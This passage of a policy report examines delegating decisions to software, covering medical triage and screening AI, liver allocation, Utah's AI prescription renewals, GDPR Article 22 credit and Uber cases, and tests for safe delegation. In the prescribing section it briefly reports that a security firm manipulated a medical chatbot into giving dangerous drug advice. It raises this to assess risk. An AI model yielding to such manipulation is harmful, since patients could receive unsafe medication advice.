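| Services CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

The last row suggests that the programme caused most of the drop, because services outside it changed much less. But the effect faded between the first and second quarters, and Neprash and Barnett couldn't tell whether the procedures that didn't happen would have been wasteful. The figures also don't show how much of the drop came from good decisions by the software and how much from paperwork that put doctors off asking for approval.

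Congress hasn't settled WISeR's future. A Senate attempt to repeal the programme failed in July by 46 votes to 50. A House committee had voted to cut off its funding, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December.

### When putting one patient first puts another behind

An insurer's software can safely approve a request because approving one doesn't require refusing another. But when a hospital has only one free bed, moving one patient up the queue pushes someone else down. A rule that lets software approve but not refuse therefore gives little guidance about triage, the sorting of patients by urgency.

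In most American emergency departments, a nurse assigns each arrival a level from 1, for someone who needs immediate lifesaving treatment, to 5, for the least urgent cases. A 2023 study by Dana Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million visits to hospitals in northern California estimated that the assigned level understated the patient's urgency in 3.3% of visits and overstated it in 28.9%. Tools such as TriageGO use the patient's age, symptoms, vital signs and medical history to suggest a level, and the nurse decides. Keeping the nurse adds little delay, since someone has to take the patient's blood pressure anyway. Software is more useful afterwards, because it can keep rechecking patients in a crowded waiting room that no nurse has time to watch.

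Hospitals learned the risks of this kind of monitoring from older alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used alert from the records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The alert missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it flagged 18% of all stays. A year later, Roy Adams and colleagues reported better results for a different system. Patients with sepsis died less often when a clinician confirmed its alert within three hours, though those patients may have differed in other ways. Both systems predate today's language models, so these results are limited evidence of what current AI can do, but hospitals still have reason to test an alert on their own patients.

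Language models have done better in newer studies, at least when they work from a clinician's notes. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of 76 real emergency patients as they stood at triage. It named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors who read the same records. Neither the model nor the doctors could see the patients, so the comparison left out what a nurse learns from a grey face or laboured breathing. The study also tested diagnosis, which is not quite the same as deciding who is treated first.

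Models have done worse when patients consult them directly. In another 2026 study, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, on written cases and found that it recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but in some cases of dangerous diabetes complications it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. In an experiment by Andrew Bean and colleagues with 1,298 people in Britain, language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 95% of the test cases, but people who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details when describing the case.

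Newer models have overtaken all of those tested and probably make fewer medical mistakes. It is less certain that they can get a frightened person to mention the right symptom. On this evidence, a hospital could reasonably let software move a waiting patient up the queue, but letting a chatbot send people home would be much riskier.

### Who gets the liver

Britain has gone further with donated livers. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. Patients about to die of sudden liver failure come first, on a separate list. For the others, a formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor to estimate how long the patient would live with and without this liver. The score is the difference between the two estimates. A surgeon can turn the liver down for the selected patient but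 generally can't give it to someone else on the hospital's list.

Both estimates stop at five years, which puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose Priya is 30 and Tom is 62.

| Expected years of life | Priya, 30 | Tom, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, without a transplant | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Within five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Benefit that the score counts | 1.6 | 2.5 |
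| Over a lifetime, without a transplant | 4 | 2 |
| Over a lifetime, with a transplant | 34 | 14 |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 | 12 |

Tom gets the liver, though Priya would gain two and a half times as many years from it. The limit makes their prospects after surgery look almost the same, so the score depends mostly on who would die sooner without a transplant, usually the older patient. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 on younger patients who kept waiting while livers went to others, and researchers have since confirmed that the score favours older people.

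The five-year limit can be defended on the grounds that predictions over 30 years would be far less reliable and that a lifetime measure would push older patients to the back of every queue. The system also replaced one in which a patient's chances depended more on which hospital they attended, and NHS Blood and Transplant has credited it with fewer deaths on the waiting list. But a technical setting largely determined whether to save the person who would die soonest or the one who would gain most, which is the kind of hard choice Kozlovski describes.

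People can decide much better when they write the formula than when a doctor reviews each offer, provided they first check how the formula treats each age group. A surgeon who argues for Priya doesn't know Tom, and if every surgeon could override the score, the livers might go to the patients with the most persuasive doctors. The people who write the formula should also give patients like Priya a way to challenge the formula itself, because her score may contain no error to correct.

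### Screening and prescribing without a doctor

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first diagnostic AI that works without a doctor. The system, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, looks for eye damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness if untreated. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a doctor checking the photographs first.

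In the trial behind the approval, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested 900 people at ten clinics. The software caught 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If 1,000 people with diabetes take the test and 100 have more than mild disease, the software finds 87 of them and refers about 84 others to an unnecessary appointment. The harm is to the 13 people it misses, who are wrongly reassured.

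An eye specialist might catch all 100, but only if every patient turns up. If 60% keep their appointments, a perfect specialist finds 60, which is 27 fewer than the software. The specialist does better only when attendance is above 87%. In a trial with 164 young people by Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024), everyone offered the AI test during an ordinary diabetes visit took it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor had an exam within six months. Many adults will be more diligent, but few health systems get 87% of adults with diabetes to an eye specialist every year.

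The World Health Organization accepted similar reasoning in 2021, when it said software could replace human readers of chest X-rays in screening for tuberculosis. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists. As with the eye test, a positive result leads to a further test before any treatment.

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. It covers about 190 common drugs, but not painkillers or drugs for attention deficit disorder. Patients answer questions about symptoms and side effects, and the software checks their medical history, then either renews the prescription or refers them to a doctor. Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software may renew drugs in that class alone, and the company carries malpractice insurance for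 the software's decisions.

The case for letting software renew prescriptions depends on how much harm the wait for a doctor does. Suppose 10,000 people need renewals. Doctors wrongly renew 30 prescriptions, but the wait leaves 500 people without their medicine for a week. Software wrongly renews 50 and leaves nobody waiting. If the drug prevents seizures, leaving 500 people without it for a week is clearly worse than 20 extra mistakes. If it lowers cholesterol, a week without it hardly matters, but the extra mistakes might. Doctors who sign renewals in bulk may also catch fewer mistakes than their patients assume.

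But software has weaknesses that a tired doctor doesn't. In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous drug advice. A patient who wants a drug has a motive to try the same. The first 250 renewals might not reveal such manipulation, and they are too few to measure rare mistakes. If one renewal in 500 caused serious harm, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing no such harm in 250 renewals.

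### Where there are few clinicians

The World Health Organization expects a global shortage of about 11 million health workers by 2030. For someone who lives a day's journey from the nearest specialist, the alternative to software may be no diagnosis, so software can do a lot of good even if it is less accurate than a doctor. The argument from respect is also weaker here, because no doctor would have taken moral responsibility for the case anyway. But this supports letting software decide alone only where clinicians really are scarce, not where a hospital has created the shortage by dismissing its triage nurses.

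Many poor health systems have some clinicians, and AI can help them without replacing them. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits in 2025. Some of the clinicians had a tool that warned them of possible mistakes but left the decisions to them. According to doctors who reviewed the records, these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the tool.

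A clinician's judgement matters most when the deciding facts aren't in the patient's record, such as how the patient looks or what they are afraid to say. Clinicians also need to keep practising that judgement. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a growth fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to take over when the software fails should probably have them work without it some of the time.

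## Credit and dismissal: whether the European right is enforced

Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted solely automated decisions since May 2018, but for years few regulators or courts applied it to private companies. Most of the cases since then concern credit and platform work. Lenders can generally keep using software to refuse applicants if they explain the decisions better, but Uber received the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR for suspending drivers without human review.

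### From a score to a refusal

To build its score, a credit bureau searches the records of past borrowers for facts, such as missed payments, that distinguished those who repaid from those who didn't, and gives each fact a weight. The weights that apply to a new applicant add up to an estimate of the risk of default. The German bureau SCHUFA collects data from more than 10,000 companies, according to Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*.

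The lender then sets the threshold. Ana's bank refused her €8,000 loan because it lends only when the risk of default is below 10%, and hers was 12%. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank €600 and a default costs it €5,400. If *p* is the risk of default, lending makes money on average only if

(1 − *p*) × €600 > *p* × €5,400, which means *p* < 10%.

At a 12% default rate, the bank would lose €120 on the average loan, because one default costs as much as nine repaid loans earn. But 88 of every 100 applicants like Ana would have repaid, so the bank can turn away mostly reliable people even when the score is perfectly accurate about the group.

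Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and refuse anyone below a minimum. The bureau can then say that the lender decided, while the lender may not know how the bureau calculated the score.

### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to intervene. OQ took the case to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

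In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. It held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a solely automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

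Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was far from clear that a score counts as a decision. The ruling also limits what a lender can achieve by adding a human reviewer. Marek could spend ten minutes on each file, but if he still refused nearly everyone with a poor bureau score, the bureau would have made a solely automated decision before he opened the file. This partly addresses the European Commission's 1992 worry about people deferring to computers.

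Proving that a lender draws strongly on a score is harder, since the bank holds the evidence. SCHUFA responded to the judgment by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not decisive on its own. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that a company that pays for scores relies on them decisively, unless someone shows otherwise. A court in Bamberg reached a similar conclusion from the score's commercial use and letters from banks, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. But in its *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), the Munich appeal court OLG München found no basis for a general ban on automated scoring where the claimant hadn't shown a specific violation.

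### What a company has to explain

In the other leading case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent information that suggested her credit was very good, and said it had given certain data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already provided enough information.

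In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form CK could understand. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed list of every step wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

In such an explanation, the bank might tell Ana that without the two missed payments on her report, the estimate would have been 8% and it would have lent to her. She could answer at once that the payments belong to someone with the same name. She would have learned more about the model from a formula with forty coefficients, but it would have been harder for her to see what to dispute.

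A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must then give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't exclude the customer's right to an explanation in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did.

### Germany made scoring lawful again

After the SCHUFA judgment, German credit bureaus needed an exception to Article 22. The CJEU seriously doubted that existing German law provided one, according to *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), an assessment by iff, a Hamburg institute that studies financial services. In April 2026 the German parliament therefore added section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November.

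The new law authorises scoring by credit bureaus but bars them from using sensitive data, bank account information and addresses. Using addresses could lower a reliable payer's score because of who lives nearby. People can also ask which of their data went into the score, how the data were weighted, which data influenced the score most, and how informative the score is. SCHUFA had refused to give OQ most of these details.

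Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established ways of preventing fraud. SCHUFA was more positive. Its entry in the parliament's lobbying register, *Umsetzung der Transparenzanforderungen gewährleisten, Klarstellung d. Zweckbegrenzung der zur Score-Erstellung genutzten Daten* (Lobbyregister, 2024), described the earlier draft of section 37a as a secure legal framework. This is understandable, since the judgment had treated SCHUFA's main product as prohibited unless an exception applied, and the law supplied one.

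SCHUFA has also simplified its scoring. Blasek (2025) describes the old system as using more than 250 criteria to produce six scores for different industries. The new score uses twelve criteria, and people can look it up online. SCHUFA says its push for transparency began in 2022, so the judgment may not be the only reason for the change. Disputes have continued since the judgment. In November 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had to explain how it arrived at one consumer's score of 85.96%, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

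None of this requires a person to look at an application before a bank refuses it. German borrowers now get better explanations of decisions and have some control over which data count.

### Fines for refusals without reasons

Regulators who fined lenders have also concentrated on whether the lenders explained their decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit, and the company didn't answer adequately when they asked why. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. In a similar case in 2023, Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 after a customer with a high income and a good credit record couldn't find out why the bank had refused him a card.

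Some other decisions have challenged the automation itself. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions an Austrian ruling of September 2025 that found certain automated credit indicators unlawful under Article 22, and a Berlin judgment of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes. But in the German cases that ended in fines, the lenders were penalized for failing to give reasons.

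### The American rule on reasons

The United States reached a similar position more directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender can refuse someone entirely by software, but it must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or say how to get them. The lender could not simply tell Ana that she "didn't reach the required score"; it would have to give a specific reason, such as two missed payments on her credit report. A separate law would entitle her to a free copy of that report and let her dispute the entry with the credit bureau.

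This duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision. If Ana's bank were American, it would gain nothing by hiring Marek to confirm refusals, because it would owe her the same reasons either way. Under Article 22, his involvement might persuade a regulator that she has no special protection. But the American rule doesn't give Ana the right to have anyone at the bank reconsider the decision. If the reasons are accurate but the decision is foolish, she can only apply elsewhere.

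Complicated models make it harder to give specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that supervises many lenders, said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is complex. In 2023 it added that a lender can't just tick the closest item on the bureau's sample form. If a lender refused someone because of where they shop, "insufficient income" would be false, and "purchasing history" might be too vague.

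It is unclear how far the bureau still stands by this guidance in 2026. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, when its new leadership was cutting back its work. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and its implementing regulation, not the guidance, and applicants can sue under the act themselves. A lender that relies on an unexplainable model therefore still takes a legal risk, even if the bureau is less likely to act.

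### Why people tolerate automated credit

Few people campaign for a right to have a bank manager judge their loan application, though a refusal can keep someone from buying a home or a car they need for work. One reason is that a refusal doesn't accuse the applicant of wrongdoing; the bank is only declining to take a risk on people like Ana. The bank also has more reason to be right than a benefits agency does, because it loses €600 whenever it turns away someone who would have repaid.

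Lenders also find out whether many of their predictions were right, but only for the applicants they accept, because they can see whether those people repay. To check its estimate for people like Ana, the bank could lend to 500 applicants with a 12% risk, at an expected cost of €60,000. A large lender can easily afford that, but a parole board could hardly run the same experiment.

Human loan officers were not an attractive alternative either, because they could refuse people over an accent or an address and nobody could audit their reasons. But the evidence that software is fairer is mixed. In a 2022 study of American mortgages, Robert Bartlett and colleagues found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest than others with the same risk. Compared with other lenders, online lenders had a similar gap for one major type of mortgage and a smaller gap for some others.

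The law also requires lenders to refuse some people. Under the German act that introduced section 37a, banks may make a consumer loan only if the borrower will probably meet the obligations (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). That duty would hardly justify refusing Ana, who has an 88% chance of repaying. The bank refuses her because lending to her is unprofitable.

The best reason for tolerating automated refusals is that another lender may approve the applicant, but this reason is weaker when lenders use the same credit bureau, because they may all reject the same people. Errors are also more likely for people with short credit histories, since a model has little data on them. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson estimated in 2021 that American credit scores were noisier for minority and low-income applicants, largely for this reason. A human reviewer who reads only the same limited file can't do much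 better, but one who asks for two years of rent receipts might. That supports letting refused applicants add evidence, which matters more than having a person sign each refusal.

### Uber's drivers in court

When Uber closes a full-time driver's account, usually because of a judgment about their conduct, the driver loses their income that day. Drivers from Britain and Portugal, backed by a British drivers' union, sued the company in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

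Uber answered that its software only flagged suspicious activity and that specialists in Kraków, Poland, had made the decisions. The district court accepted this in March 2021. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 and held that the dismissals were solely automated decisions, because Uber hadn't shown that the employees in Kraków played more than a symbolic part. For example, it hadn't established what qualifications they had or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

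The two courts considered much the same arrangement, but the appeal court reached a different result because it expected Uber to prove what its reviewers did, not just that they existed. By that standard, Ana's bank would have to produce Marek's logs.

In a companion judgment, the court found that software that allocates rides and sets fares can also affect drivers significantly, so Uber had to explain how the software worked. Uber was slow to comply with the judgment on dismissals, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for not giving drivers the information they had won the right to see.

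### The €825 million fine

A separate complaint led to the largest penalty so far under Article 22. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of Uber drivers, 171 by the official count. It extended the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the case passed to the Dutch authority, which began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

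The complaint led to three fines. The Dutch authority fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for telling drivers too little about their data, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States without proper protection. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824.99 million for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's software checked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or drivers who accepted trips without meaning to complete them. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the software temporarily suspended some drivers flagged for suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

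Both kinds of flag can mislead. A detour may avoid a closed road, and a driver who cancels a trip may have found a drunk passenger at the kerb. A low average rating can come from a few passengers who disliked the fare. Anyone who phoned the driver could learn this in minutes, but a suspended driver loses the day's earnings even if Uber restores the account the next day.

The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises findings that Uber broke the prohibition on solely automated decisions and didn't tell drivers enough about them. It also reports that Uber has stopped the violations. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said someone should have looked at these decisions first.

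Uber has appealed, and no court has yet ruled on the fine. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also says that it never closed an account permanently without human review, which directly disputes the finding on ratings. It told ABC News that the policies were "discontinued years ago" and that drivers can appeal its decisions (*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026).

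Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because the company removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million per driver. But the fine also covers suspensions for suspected fraud, and it punishes conduct over several years. PPC Land calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, less than half the legal maximum.

With only 126 removals in the year, the company would have a weaker case for arguing, under the contract exception, that it needed full automation because it had too many cases. Reviewing each removal for twenty minutes would have taken 42 hours in total. Even at two hours each, including a call to every driver, the reviews would have taken one employee less than two months. Suspensions for suspected fraud were presumably far more numerous, so the argument is more plausible for them.

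The drivers get nothing from the fine. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a claim for compensation. Another foundation, WIE International, has brought a broader case in the Netherlands. In *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from its summons, it argues that Uber also violates Article 22 when software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Its experts estimate that 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these estimates. If the argument succeeds, Article 22 will apply to thousands of small decisions a day, too many for anyone to sensibly review one at a time.

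### Delivery riders in Italy

Italy's data protection authority had imposed much smaller fines earlier, in 2021: €2.6 million on the delivery company Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, and €2.5 million on its competitor Deliveroo. Both companies used software that rated riders and let those with better ratings choose shifts first. The authority found, among other things, that the companies hadn't explained these systems properly and that Foodinho's riders had no adequate way to get human intervention or contest a decision.

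In October 2022 a rider for Glovo, Sebastian Galassi, died in a traffic accident in Florence. The company then sent an automatic message to his account saying it had deactivated him for breaking its terms. The authority opened a new investigation and in November 2024 fined Foodinho again, this time €5 million, over its treatment of more than 35,000 riders, which again included unlawful automated decisions. The first fine evidently hadn't been enough to change the system, and the second, at roughly €140 per rider, wasn't much of a deterrent either.

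### How long cases take and who brings them

The main cases have moved slowly:

| Case | Who started it | First step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | One refused borrower | Complaint, October 2018 | CJEU judgment, December 2023 |
| Dun & Bradstreet | One phone customer | Complaint, by 2019 | CJEU judgment, February 2025 |
| Amsterdam judgments | Drivers and their union | Lawsuits, 2020 | Appeal judgments, April 2023 |
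| Uber fine | 171 drivers through a rights group | Complaint, 2020 | Fine, August 2026, under appeal |
| Second Foodinho fine | Italy's regulator | Investigation after a death in October 2022 | Fine, November 2024 |

By the time of the SCHUFA judgment, OQ had waited five years to learn whether Article 22 applied, and SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. CK won her case in 2019 but still had no proper explanation in 2025. Neither woman got a useful answer while she still needed the loan or the phone, though later claimants can rely on both judgments.

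Drivers have organised more successfully than borrowers. They effectively share an employer, talk to each other, and notice when the same thing happens to several of them. Refused borrowers don't know one another, and most can't tell whether the decision was automated. PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people didn't know they had a right to human intervention. It also reports that Dutch regulators imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023.

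Courts may also reduce large fines. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. The Uber fine would be a much weaker warning if a court cut it to €50 million in 2030.

### Whether companies just add a reviewer

The easiest way to respond to a ban on solely automated decisions is to have someone approve them. Uber's team in Kraków satisfied one court and failed only on appeal. SCHUFA's remark about its customers has a similar effect, because if banks say that the score is only one factor, the bureau can argue that it made no decision.

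There isn't enough evidence to tell how common nominal review has become. Uber now says it uses human reviews, and the Dutch authority accepts that the violations have ended, but neither has published how often reviewers overturn the software's decisions. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms more reason to fake review, because they can't rely on an exception instead. A platform with thousands of fraud flags a week will be tempted to hire a few people who only click to confirm or reject each one. It could avoid much of the pressure to review quickly by letting most drivers keep working until someone has checked the flag, and suspending drivers before review only where passengers might be in danger.

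Regulators can find out more if they don't wait for complaints. Job applicants are even less likely than borrowers to learn that software rejected them, and they have no union at the company that turned them down. The EDPB plans to examine automated recruitment in 2027. In earlier joint exercises of this kind, national authorities sent the same questions to many organisations or opened their own investigations. If they ask employers how many applications each recruiter reviews in an hour and how often recruiters overturn the software's rejections, they could measure nominal human review across a whole sector for the first time.

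## Which tests separate decisions that can be delegated from those that cannot

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, grouped the factors in deciding whether to delegate a task to AI into motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. They collected about 1,000 survey responses on 100 tasks, using a scale from 1 (a person works alone) to 4 (AI works alone). No task averaged 3.5 or higher, and judging a defendant's risk of reoffending averaged 1.8. People wanted more automation where they trusted the AI's ability, but their choices had no significant link with how much damage a failure could do. However, respondents imagined handing a task over, not living with the result, and a claimant may have good reason to fear software that an agency trusts.

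Newer checklists describe the task itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics, including how bad a failure would be, whether it is reversible, and how easy the work is to check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, uses five characteristics. Both papers concern AI systems that do technical work, but many of their criteria also suit decisions about people, and some already appear in law, for example in Canada's impact levels. Seven tests are worth comparing.

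### Severity

Under a severity test, a person must decide whenever a mistake could do more than a set amount of harm to someone's liberty, health, income or housing, because more harmful actions require more certainty. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) expresses this as a rule that software may act alone only if the action is likely enough to be within its authority. The required probability never falls as severity rises.

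The same idea applies to refusals. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly paying it, and let *p* be the chance that the claim is invalid. Refusing does less expected harm only if

*p* > 9 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 90%.

If a wrongful refusal is 99 times as bad, the agency needs to be 99% sure.

A test based on how severe the harm could be would sensibly leave parole decisions to people and let software charge fines for overdue library books. But it would also require a specialist to read every diabetic patient's eye photographs, because missing diabetic eye disease can lead to blindness. If fewer patients were screened as a result, more might go blind.

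### Reversibility

The reversibility test allows software to decide alone if someone can undo a person's loss before it becomes permanent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". The test correctly separates a blocked card payment, which the customer can retry a minute later, from a year in prison.

The reversibility test goes wrong when an institution calls a decision reversible because people can apply again. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software to sort visa applications and rates the effects as moderate and reversible at most, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a University of Toronto study, compared the department's documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. One was due to give birth in November and needed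 her parents' help, but the department had refused them visitor visas. Visas granted in December would have come too late for the birth. A better test would therefore measure how often people get their losses restored in time.

### Discretion

A person must decide wherever the law lets the decision-maker weigh circumstances or apply a vague standard, and software may decide where the facts settle the result. *The Automated Administrative State* argues that agencies have their powers partly because they have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that gives up both by automating weakens the case for its authority.

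This test works well for a headteacher's decision whether to exclude a pupil for "serious misconduct", which takes judgment, and for issuing a bus pass to everyone at 66, which takes only a date of birth. It works badly for HMRC's Child Benefit checks. The fixed limit on time abroad required no judgment, but HMRC stopped payments to thousands of eligible families because its travel data was incomplete. A legislature can also satisfy the test by removing discretion from a decision, as Louisiana did when it made a low-risk score a condition of parole.

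### Granting or refusing

Under this test, software may grant what people ask for, but a person must judge the case before a request is refused or a benefit is removed or reduced. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a version of this approach. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a process in which software approves the eligibility of routine applicants who want to stay in Canada as visitors and sends the rest to an officer. An officer also does the background checks and makes the final decision on every application. A 2025 IRCC briefing, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, states that the models are "never to automatically refuse applicants".

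The general argument for this design starts with who is harmed by a mistake. A wrongful refusal harms an applicant who may not know it is wrong or be able to fight it. A wrongful approval usually harms the institution, which can check samples of its approvals and has a strong reason to. Approvals also need no hearing, because the applicant has what they wanted.

Automating approvals gives officials more time for difficult cases. Spending twenty minutes on each of 10,000 applications takes about 3,330 hours. If software approves 7,000 of them, officials can spend a full hour on each of the remaining 3,000 and still finish sooner.

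Software could also reach people who never apply. According to *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, about five million eligible Americans a year don't claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, missing out on about $7 billion, or an average of about $1,400 each. If the government already has their earnings records, software could pay many of them without refusing anyone.

The main objection is that sorting applications by software can influence refusals even when officers make them. Suppose officers would approve 94% of all applications, and software approves 70% as routine. Officers would then refuse six of the remaining 30 in every hundred, so the refusal rate among the files they see would rise from 6% to 20%. They may start to expect a reason to refuse. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each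 temporary-resident application, and that a high-risk flag encourages them to look for grounds for refusal. Another lawyer said applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them.

IRCC also uses machine learning to derive some of its rules from past decisions. If officers used to refuse one nationality unfairly, software trained on those decisions may automatically approve fewer applicants of that nationality and leave the rest waiting longer. An agency can reduce both problems by comparing automatic approvals across groups and by sending officers some routine files at random, without marking them.

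The test fails when a wrongful approval hurts somebody else. Software should not issue gun licences just because the applicants want them, and giving one patient a donated liver means refusing it to another. The test is also too strict for card payments, since a bank can't have someone review each suspicious purchase while the customer waits at the till.

### Whether the person can go elsewhere

Under this test, a person must make the decision when the applicant can't realistically get the same thing from anyone else. Applicants with alternatives can go elsewhere after a mistake, and a company that makes too many mistakes loses customers. The test is therefore stricter for the only office that pays disability benefits than for a shop that refuses to sell someone shoes in instalments.

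Counting the organisations that could make a decision can mislead as a test of whether to delegate it to AI. Only the council can issue a parking fine on its streets, yet few drivers need an official to study the photograph before the fine goes out. Conversely, five lenders that buy the same credit score may offer an applicant only one real chance.

### Whether anyone can measure the errors

Software may decide alone only if people can measure its error rate without relying on the software itself, and that rate is below an agreed limit. Without this measurement, nobody can tell whether the software is good enough or getting worse. The test allows automated eye screening, because a specialist can reread a sample of the photographs. It rules out automatically rejecting job applicants for "poor cultural fit", which has no agreed right answer.

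However, it might let software refuse Leon parole, since researchers can check the forecast, but they can't check the judgment that a 40% risk is too high. A measured error rate can also become outdated when people learn to manipulate the software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore treats exposure to manipulation as a separate criterion, which matters for software that prescribes drugs people may want for the wrong reasons.

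### Whether waiting does harm

Software may decide alone if waiting for a person would do more harm than the software's extra mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to make it. If a bank has two seconds to stop a payment and an analyst needs five minutes, the ratio is 0.007, and nobody can approve each decision. The ratio is above 2,000 when an agency has 30 days before the next benefit payment and an official needs twenty minutes, so the agency can't justify skipping the review by citing urgency.

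The urgency test works well for people fleeing a war. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a temporary system that could automatically give final approval for Ukrainians' emergency travel. The test works badly for child protection. If a score suggests that a child is in danger tonight, waiting until Monday could be fatal, but that is a reason to send a social worker immediately, not to let software take the child from the family. Urgency is a better argument for delegating a short, temporary measure than for delegating a final decision.

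### A measure of uncorrected harm

A simple formula makes it easier to compare decisions:

uncorrected harm = *N* × *w* × *u* × *L*

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *w* is the share that are wrongful and adverse, *u* is the share of those that nobody corrects in time, and *L* is the loss in each uncorrected case. The inputs below are illustrative.

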